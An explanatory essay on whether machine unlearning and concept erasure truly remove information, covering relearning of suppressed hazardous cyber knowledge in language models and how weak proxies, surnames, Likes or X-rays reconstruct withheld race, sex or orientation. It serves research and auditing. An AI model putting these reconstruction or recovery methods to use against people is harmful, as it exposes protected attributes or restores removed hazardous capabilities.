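# Does unlearning remove a capability from a neural network, or leave enough behind to rebuild it?

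## What it means to remove something from a neural network

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, through a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program's outputs fit the data. People often want to remove something from the trained network, such as one person's records, a copyrighted book, instructions for breaking into computers, or a property like sex or race that should play no part in a decision. *Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. *Concept erasure* transforms the numbers a network computes along the way so that nobody can predict a chosen concept from them. With both methods, what remains in the network can still imply what was removed, just as the other columns of a spreadsheet can imply the contents of a deleted one.

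### A lending model and a language model

Suppose a bank trains a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) prohibits US lenders from considering sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction". Lenders may not even ask for it, apart from some exceptions in the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a bank regulator's guide to the law. So the bank deletes the sex column from its data and trains the model on the rest.

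Researchers call this policy fairness through unawareness. The standard objection, which the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) repeats, is that other columns can stand in for the missing one. Sex is here a *withheld attribute*, a property that the bank deliberately leaves out of the model's inputs, and a *proxy* is any remaining variable with a statistical association to it. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) works through just such a bank and measures two things about each candidate proxy: its association with gender and its influence on the loan decision. Both matter, since a column can track sex closely and still change no decision. (The legal weight of a proxy is a separate matter. Under a US rule that the law firm Orrick (2026) summarised in April 2026, neutral criteria break the credit law only where they act as proxies and the lender applies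 them with discriminatory intent.)

Many weak proxies together can reveal a lot, even if each reveals little alone. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) uses the term "redundant encoding" for the extreme case, in which some other test is practically equivalent to checking the deleted field. In its example, a long history of online activity can reveal a user's sexual orientation even after the site has deleted the profile fields that state it. More generally, *redundancy* means that the same information, or the means of computing it, is in more than one place.

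Suppose a company has a language model, a network that produces text by predicting one word or word-piece after another. The model's training text included explanations of how to attack computer systems, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts among the hazardous knowledge that developers try to remove. The company collects examples of this material, the *forget set*, and trains the model further until it stops answering questions about them. It also picks a *retain set*, material on which the model should perform as well as before. After this training, the facts may have left the network, or the company may have achieved only *suppression*, which means the information is still there but harder to express.

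The bank and the company want to remove different kinds of things. Sex is a property that varies between applicants, and the bank wants a model that cannot work it out for a new applicant. A fact, such as that a certain flaw affects a certain version of a program, stays the same whatever the user types, and the model must either store it or deduce it. Finding flaws in unfamiliar code is a capability, and it draws on skills that ordinary programmers also need, such as reading code.

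The boundaries of facts and capabilities are also unclear. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also forget that the Eiffel Tower is in France's capital. They also imagine a model trained without permission on a collection of worked mathematical solutions. It could stop answering every question in the collection but keep the general mathematical skill that the collection helped build.

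### Where the removal can happen

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called *weights*, adds the results, usually applies a simple non-linear step, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is its *representation* of that input, and the individual numbers in it are called activations. Activations change with every applicant or sentence, but the weights are fixed by training and stay the same for every input. An applicant's sex can therefore show up in a representation while the network processes that applicant's file. The fact about the software flaw has to persist between questions, so it must be stored in the weights. Shankar and colleagues stress that such knowledge is spread over many weights, which other knowledge shares.

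The bank acted on an *input channel*. It cut off one column, and whatever the other columns imply still flows in.

Concept erasure edits a layer's representation, which is its list of activations. The bank could feed the file into the network and then edit the activations at some layer so that they no longer show the person's sex. *LEACE* (2023) does this with a fixed formula, at one layer or at every layer in turn. The usual goal is *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear predictor (one that only takes a weighted sum of the activations) can predict the erased concept better than a constant guess. Nonlinear predictors may still succeed.

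Unlearning changes a model's weights, and most methods do this through further training. For example, the training may raise the model's error on the forget set (examples of what it should lose) while keeping error low on the retain set (examples of what it should keep). A filter that blocks certain questions or answers can be a sensible product decision, but as Yoon and colleagues point out, it leaves the weights unchanged.

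The last place to intervene is the training data. A developer can leave the attack manuals out before training, so the model doesn't learn from them and nothing needs to be removed afterwards. Redundancy matters here too, because the remaining documents may state the same facts in other words or contain enough for the model to infer them.

### Measuring what is left

Researchers look for information inside a network with a *probe*, a small, separate classifier. As *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes, they run the network on labelled inputs, save the representation at one layer, and train the probe to predict the labels from it. If the probe does well, the information is present, though the network may not use it. The information may also be present when a probe fails, because a different probe might find it.

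A common measure for probes is the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a probe for "woman" gives three women the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two men 0.5 and 0.2. The woman scores higher in five of the six woman–man pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score with an overall AUC of 0.5 can still discriminate well within subgroups. For example, it might rank women above men among applicants who repaid and below them among applicants who defaulted, and the two differences could cancel out overall.

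*Mutual information* does not depend on any one probe. It measures how much learning one thing shifts the odds on another, on average. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, write it as

I(x; y) = E_x [ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ],

where p(y) is the probability of y before seeing x, p(y|x) is the probability afterwards, KL is a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, and E_x averages over the values of x. Let half of the applicants be women, so that sex is worth one bit, like a coin toss. A column that always matches sex carries 1 bit about it and an unrelated column carries 0. A column that matches for three in four women and three in four men carries about 0.19 bits. Used as a score, the same column has an AUC of 0.75.

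If a representation has no mutual information with sex, and the later layers receive no other input, then no computation in those layers can recover it. But nobody can measure mutual information exactly for a large network. Probes give only a lower bound, and linear guardedness rules out recovery only by linear probes.

An AUC of 0.5 is also not always the right baseline, because information the data's user is allowed to have can partly reveal a withheld attribute. He and colleagues distinguish what this permitted information reveals from what a representation adds. If 60% of women and 40% of men carry some permitted label, the label alone gives an AUC of 0.6 for sex. A probe that scores 0.6 may have found only the label, although the score cannot prove that.

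### Three standards of success

The least demanding standard concerns only behaviour. A language model meets it if, after unlearning, it fails or declines to answer questions about, for example, computer attacks. WMDP, a widely used set of questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, tests only this behaviour, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that it measures whether a capability has been suppressed.

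Golatkar and colleagues use a network that recognises handwritten digits to explain why behaviour alone is weak evidence of removal. If an engineer cuts the tenth output to make the network forget the 9, it will never output "9" again, but every layer below it still processes a 9 as before. More generally, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that two networks can give identical outputs on all the data and still differ in their internal representations.

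A stricter standard therefore requires that nobody can read the information from inside the network, with probes or any other inspection. This is hard to establish, because a better instrument may later find what current ones miss. Unlearning might also break a single connection and leave the rest of the machinery for producing an answer almost intact. The answer would then never form, so a probe could not detect it.

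Under the third standard, researchers check for remaining knowledge by training the model again. If it relearns the knowledge faster than a model that never had it would learn it, something survived. Golatkar and colleagues use this "re-learn time" as one of their checks. Passing doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because an unlearning method can make a model slow to train on a topic while leaving knowledge of it in the weights.

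How thorough the removal needs to be depends on who might attack. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train probes on the model or retrain it, while a customer who can only type questions into a website can do neither. Shankar and colleagues use a similar scale, from behavioural suppression through weakened representations to true forgetting, and they reserve "true forgetting" for a model equivalent to one trained without the forget set.

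### Why the comparison is a retrained model

All three standards require deciding how ignorant the model should be. On a test with four options, a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the questions right by luck, and one that always picks a wrong option must have some way of telling which option is correct, so the target should not be a score of zero. Golatkar and colleagues make a related point about photographs. Anyone can infer that a deleted picture of a face probably showed two eyes, so unlearning has to remove only the additional information that came from the picture.

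A model trained from scratch on the retain set alone supplies the right level of ignorance, since the forget set never touched it. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), a position paper in favour of a different priority, still describes it as the "de facto gold standard". The formal version compares distributions, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data end with different weights. Let U be the unlearned model and R the retrained one. For every set S of possible models, the definition requires

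Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ,

and the same with U and R exchanged. With ε and δ both at zero the two are indistinguishable, and small values allow a small gap. Meeting this for the weights is enough to pass every test that anyone could run on them, including tests that nobody has invented. In practice Yong and colleagues compare an unlearned model with a whole population of retrained ones, so that ordinary variation between runs does not look like a failure to forget.

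Leaving the forget set out of retraining may not remove a capability. If the training text has 5,000 documents about one kind of attack and the forget set has 500 of them, a model retrained without the 500 will learn the attack from the other 4,500, and a perfect imitation of that model will have the capability too. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call removing the influence of the 500 documents "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the harder goal of matching a model that saw none of the 5,000. Yoon and colleagues would instead reserve "unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified forget set, but common usage covers all of these goals. For a very general capability, there may be no suitable model to compare against. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of detecting edges in images, which a network can learn from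 almost any pictures.

The lending model shows another limit of comparing a model with a retrained one. It never trained on the sex column, so with respect to that column it already is the retrained model. It passes the comparison trivially, though its representations may still reveal sex. The comparison tests whether the influence of some data is gone. Testing whether a withheld attribute is gone requires checking whether the attribute can be predicted from the representations better than by a constant guess, or better than from the permitted information alone.

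### Recovery and fresh learning

If an engineer trains an unlearned model on a text that explains an attack, and the model can then explain the attack, the earlier removal may still have worked, because the text may have taught the model the attack. *Recovery* means getting removed knowledge back from what the model still holds. To distinguish it from fresh learning, a tester needs to give the same lessons to a control model that never learned the material and compare how fast the two models learn. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a ratio for this comparison, the Anamnesis Index. If the unlearned model gets back to within a set margin of its old accuracy after 2 passes through the forgotten data, and the control needs 10, the index is 0.2. A value near 1 means that the unlearned model learned the data about as fast as the control.

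The control has to have the same training as the unlearned model, except for the removed material. A model trained on less code would learn about cyberattacks more slowly for reasons unrelated to forgetting. A tester can also retrain the unlearned model on some of the removed facts and ask about others that do not follow from them. The retraining data does not contain those answers, so if the model's accuracy on them rises above the control's, it must have kept them.

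## How weak proxies add up to a withheld attribute

If a bank deletes the sex column from its data, it can guarantee only that two applicants who match in every other column will get the same decision. The model may still be able to tell women from men. This policy is called fairness through unawareness, and *Fairness Through Awareness* presents redundant encoding as a successful attack on it. In the paper's example of a user's online history, the attribute is encoded "holographically", so no single entry holds it and deleting a few entries doesn't remove it. The paper also cites an informal study in which researchers used the preferences of a man's male friends on Facebook to predict whether he was interested in men. Such encodings can exist without the user, the advertising network or the advertisers knowing about them, so the attribute can be reconstructed without anyone intending it.

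### What deletion leaves unchanged

The mutual information I(Z; X) between the deleted column, Z, and the remaining columns taken together, X, depends only on their joint distribution among the applicants. Deleting Z from the bank's table doesn't change the applicants, so it doesn't change I(Z; X). Deletion therefore conceals Z only if I(Z; X) = 0, which means that the remaining columns have exactly the same joint distribution for women as for men. If I(Z; X) is above zero, some score computed from X ranks women above men more often than chance would.

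Someone still has to find that score, and deletion can make this harder because the bank no longer has labelled examples to learn from. But *Discrimination aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) showed that removing every discriminatory attribute is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available. The longer version, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini), gives a made-up example of a New York lender that puts 25% of the city's applicants in its "bad" credit class, but 95% of those from one neighbourhood. The lender's records don't include race, but census data show that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are black.

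Take 100 applicants from the neighbourhood and assume that they resemble its residents. Only 5 of them escape the bad class. So even if all 5 are black, at least 75 of the 80 black applicants are in it, or 94%, which is about 3.7 times the city-wide rate. The lender's rule mentions only a neighbourhood, and two percentages were enough to turn it into a statement about race. (The same arithmetic puts at least 15 of the other 20 applicants in the bad class. It shows where the burden falls and leaves the lender's motive open.)

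A trained model can reconstruct a withheld attribute without a census. Suppose women and men in the bank's records repaid at different rates, so that a model with access to the sex column would have used it. If the column is removed, any combination of other columns that stands in for sex still lowers the model's error, and training will tend to find it. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, concludes that with many columns the resulting classifier is essentially equivalent to one trained with the attribute. The chapter gives the example of a hypothetical start-up that predicts people's income from their DNA. DNA encodes ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in the United States, so the model comes to rely on ancestry although nobody designed it to. If the attribute didn't help the prediction, training would not push the model to reconstruct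 it, and the information would stay in the columns unused.

### How evidence adds

Suppose half the applicants are women, so the odds that a given applicant is a woman start at 1 to 1. A proxy with the value x changes those odds by its *likelihood ratio*, p(x | woman) / p(x | man). A ratio of 1.5 makes the odds 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If a second proxy is independent of the first, its ratio multiplies the odds again. Three such proxies that all point the same way give 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

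log odds(woman | x₁, …, x_k) = log prior odds + Σᵢ log [ p(xᵢ | woman) / p(xᵢ | man) ].

"Independent" here means independent within each sex. Two columns that both track sex will correlate across the whole table for that reason alone, but that correlation doesn't invalidate the sum.

The three ratios above all favoured "woman", but proxies usually disagree, so we need a fuller model to calculate how often their combined evidence gives the right answer. Let each proxy be a score that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in both groups, centred on +d/2 for women and −d/2 for men. The best rule for a single proxy is to guess "woman" whenever the score is above zero. This rule is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a separation of d = 0.507, it is right only 60% of the time.

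For these scores the log-likelihood ratio works out to d·x, so adding up the evidence amounts to adding up the scores. With k independent proxies, the distance between the women's average total and the men's average total is kd. The standard deviation of the total grows only to √k, because independent errors partly cancel. The separation, in standard deviations, is therefore kd/√k = d√k, and

accuracy = Φ(d√k / 2).

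That comes to about 71% with 5 proxies, 90% with 25 and 99% with 100. *Classification* plots the same effect and gives visits to pinterest.com as a real example of a weak proxy. When the chapter was written, these visits were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. The correlation was far too weak to classify anyone, but a browsing history contains many signals of that size.

This makes removal hard. If an auditor deletes 75 of the 100 proxies, the remaining 25 still identify an applicant's sex 90% of the time. The auditor would have to delete 96 to push accuracy below 70%. A column-by-column check would not raise much alarm, since each proxy has an AUC of only 0.64.

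Each proxy alone has about 0.045 bits of mutual information with sex. Across a hundred proxies that sums to 4.5 bits, but sex, split equally, contains only one bit. Much of the proxies' information must therefore overlap, which is why most of them can be removed with little effect.

The same reasoning applies to a layer of a neural network, which produces a table with a row for each input and a column for each activation. An engineer who sets the few most informative activations to zero is in the same position as the auditor. Because the best way to combine these scores is to add them, a linear probe can use all the evidence.

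### Shared errors set a ceiling

The independence assumption probably overstates how well the combined proxies predict the attribute. Suppose some of the proxies are purchase records, and a man shops for his whole household. His groceries, clothes and gifts may all resemble those of a typical female customer. A dozen columns would then wrongly indicate that he is a woman, and adding them up wouldn't cancel the error.

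To put a number on this, let the errors of any two proxies have a correlation of r within each group. The variance of the total is then k + k(k−1)r, where before it was k, and the squared separation becomes

D² = k²d² / (k + k(k−1)r) = kd² / (1 + (k−1)r).

With r = 0 this is the earlier result. With r above zero it levels off at d²/r, however many proxies anyone adds. A correlation as low as 0.1 changes the picture completely:

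| Number of proxies | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, errors correlated at 0.1 | Independent proxies that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| 5 | 71% | 68% | 3.6 |
| 25 | 90% | 75% | 7.4 |
| 100 | 99% | 78% | 9.2 |
| No limit | 100% | 79% | 10 |

Hundreds of correlated columns are therefore weak grounds for expecting near-perfect reconstruction, because their number matters less than how far their errors are shared. Shared errors limit how much the proxies reveal about the attribute, but they don't make that information easier to remove. Deleting 75 of the 100 correlated proxies lowers accuracy from 78% to 75%, a smaller drop than in the independent case.

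*How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, a study of health records, found what looks like such a ceiling. Once a model had patients' names and locations, other electronic health data added little information about their race. The cause may be different, though, because the additional data may have had little to do with race.

The ceiling holds only while no other column reveals the shared error. Suppose the bank also records whether each customer does the household's shopping, and that this is equally common among men and women. By itself, the new column reveals nothing about sex, and an auditor would pass it with an AUC of 0.5. But a model can combine it with the purchase records to correct the error they share. If the column measured that error exactly, the hundred proxies would be back above 99%.

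### Simple and complex proxies

A *simple proxy* is a single column that reveals the attribute, and a *complex proxy* is a combination of columns that does so. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives a name on a CV as an example of a simple proxy and a person's browsing history as an example of a complex one. A simple proxy is easy to find and delete. The hundred scores form a complex proxy, in which each score contributes a little.

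Complex proxies can also have parts that contribute nothing separately. Suppose married couples, each a man and a woman, apply jointly for loans on a form that lists the spouses in random order. The bank stores a row for each spouse. One column holds the couple's form of address, either "Mr and Mrs" or "Mrs and Mr", and another records whether the row belongs to the first or the second person named. Half of the women and half of the men have "Mr and Mrs" in their row, and half of each are named first, so either column alone carries zero bits about sex, but the two together carry the full bit.

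The attribute depends on whether these two columns match, so a linear probe, which can only use a weighted sum of them, could not predict it. A representation can therefore be linearly guarded even when a slightly more flexible probe recovers the attribute perfectly.

Ceccon and colleagues account for accumulation by training a classifier to predict the attribute from all the remaining columns at once. They take its AUC as the strength of the proxies. Then they delete the column most correlated with the attribute, train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until the classifier does no better than chance. Testing the columns jointly is clearly better than testing them separately, as the example of the hundred scores shows. But the procedure would fail on the married couples. Ranking by correlation would put both of their columns last for deletion, and logistic regression, the linear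 method used for the proxy strengths reported on tabular data, would give the pair an AUC of 0.5.

Even with a perfect detector, it is hard to know when to stop deleting. In the DNA example, *Classification* notes that removing a few genetic markers would not remove ancestry, and removing enough to do so would leave little to predict from. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a bank whose model learns that people in a certain postcode often default. The postcode may also correlate with racial origin. The study draws on *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), which argues that withholding such variables often removes criteria that are relevant to the decision. According to Barocas and Selbst, the only sure way to avoid systematically disadvantaging a protected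 group is to make all the decisions less accurate.

Statistics can't settle how much accuracy to give up. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) says there is no obvious way to determine how correlated an attribute, or a set of attributes, must be with a protected feature before it becomes worrying. Sets matter here because a limit on each column's correlation would let all hundred scores through.

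Small, hand-picked datasets can be an exception. *Classification* points out that some studies choose columns that are roughly independent of one another, so the attribute may have no good redundant encoding. If columns are fully independent of each other across the whole table, the mutual information each one has with sex cannot add up to more than one bit. A hundred such columns can therefore carry at most 0.01 bits each on average, compared with 0.045 for the scores in the worked example. This limit rules out heavy redundancy but still allows one strong simple proxy, or a matching pair like the form of address and the order of names.

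### Why independence from a guess is not enough

An organisation that doesn't have the true attribute often guesses it, for example from surnames or postcodes, and then adjusts its model until the scores are independent of the guess. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that this can fail even when the guess is good. They suspect that the result is folklore but could find no precise reference, so they supply counterexamples.

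In one of these there are two equally large groups, "plus" and "minus", and each person has a single feature x between 0 and 1:

| Value of x | Share of the plus group | Share of the minus group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 40% |

Within each range the values are spread evenly. The best guess is "plus" for anyone with x up to 0.5 and "minus" for anyone above, and it is right for 90% of people. Each person then gets a score of x + 0.3 if guessed to be plus, or x − 0.2 if guessed to be minus. In both guessed groups the scores run evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, so nobody can infer the guess from the score. Yet 40% of the true plus group score below 0.55, against 60% of the true minus group. Somebody who sees only the scores and guesses minus for low scorers and plus for high scorers will be right 60% of the time, the same as with one of the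 hundred proxies.

The leak comes from the people the guess gets wrong, all of whom are plus people with x above 0.75. They sit in the top half of the group guessed to be minus, and the score preserves their position there. Making the score independent of the guess removes the differences between the guessed groups, but not this difference within one of them.

The other counterexample uses a scoring formula that requires each person's true group and gives both groups the same distribution of scores. When Generali Lince and colleagues replace the true group with the guessed one in the formula, 50% of one true group and 25% of the other score above 0.625.

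There is a condition under which a guess would do. Suppose that, among people of the same true group, the guess has no further connection with the model's decisions. Let a and b be the shares of wrong guesses in the two guessed groups. Then, for a yes-or-no decision,

gap between guessed groups = (1 − a − b) × gap between true groups.

If a + b is below 1 and the gap between the guessed groups is zero, the true gap is also zero. But if the gap between the guessed groups is small, the true gap can be much larger. With a guess that is wrong 40% of the time in each guessed group, a true gap of 0.10 would look like 0.02. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) derives a bound on the error under the same condition. It advises trusting a guessed attribute only if the guess is accurate and the true gap is small,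 and points out that people who measure a gap usually do so because they suspect a large one.

The condition is also hard to meet when the guess and the decision use the same columns. In the counterexample, people in the plus group who are guessed to be minus all score above 0.55, while those guessed correctly score anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, so the guess and the score are related even within the true plus group. Zhu and colleagues found that guessed race could give misleading results on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among defendants in the United States. Some models had a gap of about 0.02 between groups when race was guessed from last names, but a gap of over 0.10 by actual race.

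Their remedy uses several guesses. If three guessers each label everybody, there are eight possible patterns of answers, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the true size of one group and two error rates for each guesser. Two guessers would give only three numbers for five unknowns. Solving for the error rates makes it possible to correct the measured gap without learning anyone's true race. The guessers can be poor. On COMPAS, the method worked with guesses that were right about 69% of the time. This count of unknowns assumes that the guessers err independently of one another within each true group. Shared errors, which limit reconstruction of an individual's attribute, also undermine this correction.

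Even when the true attribute is available, making a category independent of it need not make the category independent of a narrower attribute. *Fairness Through Awareness* gives the example of an advertising network that must hide who is HIV-positive. Suppose the network has 100 HIV-positive users, 5 of whom have AIDS, and 10,000 HIV-negative users. It puts the 5 users with AIDS into category B with 500 of the HIV-negative users. Category B contains 5% of each group, so knowing that someone is in B doesn't help predict whether they are HIV-positive. But an advertiser that turns away everyone in B excludes every user with AIDS, while losing 5% of the HIV-negative users.

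## Withheld attributes recovered from real records and medical images

The proxies in the last section were mostly invented, so they don't show how much ordinary data reveal about sex, race or sexual orientation. Researchers can measure this by training a model on data from some people whose attribute they know and testing it on data from others.

### Facebook Likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, did this with 58,466 American volunteers and their Likes, the pages and posts they had endorsed on Facebook. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, compressed the columns into 100 summary scores, and fitted a logistic regression to those. The AUC was 0.95 for telling African American users from white ones, 0.93 for sex, 0.85 for party and 0.88 for telling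 gay men from straight men. Even for whether a user's parents had separated, it was 0.60. (The labels were rough. Ethnic origin came from looking at profile pictures, and sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field.)

The paper describes the AUC of 0.88 as correct discrimination "in 88% of cases", but each case is a pair of men, one gay and one straight. A high AUC can go with many wrong guesses about individuals when the attribute is rare, and only 4.3% of the men had a profile that marked them as gay. If the scores followed the bell curves of the last section, a cut-off that flagged half of the gay men would also flag about 5% of the straight men, and roughly two thirds of the flagged men would be straight.

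Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay pages such as "Being Gay". The model had to rely on popular but only moderately indicative pages such as "Britney Spears", so deleting the explicit pages would have protected very few people. Kosinski and colleagues also took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and gave the model random subsets of those Likes. Even one Like helped, and each further Like added less than the one before. Accuracy would rise in this way whether or not the weak proxies shared errors, so the curve doesn't show how close accuracy is to its limit.

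### Race from a surname and an address

Far fewer columns can be enough. US lenders mostly may not ask for an applicant's race, so regulators who want to check for discrimination have to guess it. They often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines two proxies:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. In the applicant's area live 3 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying each surname percentage by the matching residence rate gives a ratio of 1.8 to 0.4, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 82%.

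Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*, compared estimates based on surnames and addresses with the self-reported race of 1,921,133 health plan members. The overall AUC was 0.93. Combining the two sources was 41% more efficient than using surnames alone and 108% more efficient than using addresses alone. The estimates remained weak for Native American and multiracial members.

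Multiplying the two proxies is valid only if surname and area are independent within each racial group, which they aren't if relatives with the same surname live near each other. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, show that this dependence biases the estimates for minority subpopulations. They correct for it with counts of surnames by place from state voter files. Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and bias in predictions of individual ethnicity from administrative records*, use a different model to cut the error rate for non-white people by up to half.

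Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give an unusually complete picture of the errors. They applied a version of the method that also uses first names to 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. The method labelled 81% of the voters correctly, but the errors fell very unevenly:

| Self-reported race | Voters | Labelled correctly | Labelled white |
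|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 91% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 41% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |

Of the voters the method labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, which the paper reports as its accuracy for Black voters. However, the method missed about a third of all Black voters.

### What guessed race does to an audit

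These errors matter because auditors use the guesses in their calculations as if they were the true attribute. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average monthly car-insurance premium for a driver of that age and sex in that ZIP code. Premiums averaged $2.66 more for voters who reported being Black than for those who reported being white.

Guessing race has two effects on this gap. The first comes from mislabelled voters. The group labelled Black contains 82,036 white voters, who lower its average premium, and the group labelled white contains 140,072 Black voters, who raise its average. If every voter is assigned the average premium of their true group, the voters labelled Black average $2.08 above the true white average and those labelled white average $0.37 above it, so the gap shrinks to $1.71.

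But an auditor using guessed race would find a gap of $3.42, which is larger than the true one. The method tends to assign people to whichever group predominates in their ZIP code, so the guessed groups differ more in where they live than the true groups do. Premiums in this dataset depend only on place, age and sex, so errors that correlate with location also correlate with price. The guess is therefore correlated with the premium even within each true group, whereas the correction formula in the last section assumed it wasn't. After controlling for age, sex and three measures of local prosperity, the gap was still larger by guessed race ($2.27) than by self-reported race ($1.74). For Asian voters, using guessed race instead reduced the uncontrolled gap, from $2.04 to $1.77.

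An auditor without the true labels could not have known which direction the error ran. The distortion may be smaller where prices depend less on geography.

### Measuring and reducing what one column reveals

Lenders also need to decide which columns to keep. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for *proxy capacity*, the extent to which a column can be used to recreate a protected attribute. Averages over the whole column can miss much of this capacity. In one of the paper's synthetic datasets, a fifth of the people belonged to a group, and they were concentrated in a narrow range of the column's values. The column's AUC was only 0.52, but 91% of the people in its most revealing tenth belonged to the group.

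Sharma's test therefore divides a column into ranges and looks at the one with the highest share of group members. It flags the column if that share reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the likelihood ratio that the lender treats as too revealing. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of the applicants and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would demand a likelihood ratio of about 614 for the smaller group, so proxies for small minorities would nearly always pass.

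A lender could keep a flagged column, rather than delete it, by using Sharma's method of adding a correction to each person's value. A small model computes the correction from the other columns and is trained with a penalty for any range of corrected values in which the group is concentrated. Sharma tested this on Californian census data, with education as one of the columns used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. People who described their race as "some other race" were 12% of the sample but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma. One version of the correction lowered the group's highest share in any range to 16% and kept 77% of the accuracy that the education column had added.

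Sharma acknowledges that several columns can each pass the test and still reveal the group jointly. For the correction, this problem is unavoidable. The corrected value is the original value plus a function of the other columns, and the lender's model receives those other columns too. A model that learned the function could subtract it and have the original value back. The mutual information between the group and the whole table is therefore the same as before, and the correction only makes the information harder to use. (Sharma works for Upstart, a lending platform that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.)

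### Race in X-rays

An auditor can at least read the column names in a bank's records and consider whether a column might be a proxy for a withheld attribute. The pixels of an X-ray have no such names, and radiologists have generally assumed that a patient's race is almost impossible to see in an X-ray.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or white. They used three collections of chest X-rays, with 680,000 images from about 209,000 patients. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even when a network trained on one collection labeled images from another. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

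The researchers then checked whether known differences between the racial groups could explain how well the networks predicted race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the image networks still scored between 0.91 and 0.95.

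Under the bell-curve model of the last section, reaching an AUC of 0.97 would take about 24 independent sets of evidence, each as strong as the one that gave 0.65. So the measured characteristics leave most of the result unexplained. But when the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75, which fits this conclusion less well. Disease patterns may have helped the other networks more than the separate tests suggest, or the rebalancing may have left too little training data.

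Gichoya and colleagues also tried to find the information by removing parts of the images:

| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Clipping the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| Reducing the resolution to 160 × 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| Adding noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.64–0.72 |
| Covering the regions that seemed most important to the network | 0.67 or higher |

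The researchers divided the images into a grid of nine squares and found that removing any one square made little difference to how well a network predicted race. A single square was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image, although some squares contained little information. They also used filters that split an image by spatial frequency, which separates coarse shapes from fine texture. Networks trained only on the coarse part did well until the images were very degraded, and networks trained only on the fine part still did well when the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the images were X-rays.

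The squares and the filters show redundancy clearly. If one ninth of an image predicts race nearly as well as the whole image, the squares must contain largely the same information about race, and deleting one accomplishes nothing. Noise and blurring are weaker evidence of redundancy, because they removed much of the signal. The paper concludes that no reasonable amount of noise or loss of resolution solves the problem, which is right if the goal is an AUC of 0.5, or chance. The bone test is also imperfect, because clipping the brightest pixels may have left some bone visible.

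### One pervasive signal or many ordinary proxies

None of this shows what the networks detected. They may have picked up some physical trace of race throughout the body, or they may have combined many ordinary differences in age, health and how hospitals take images.

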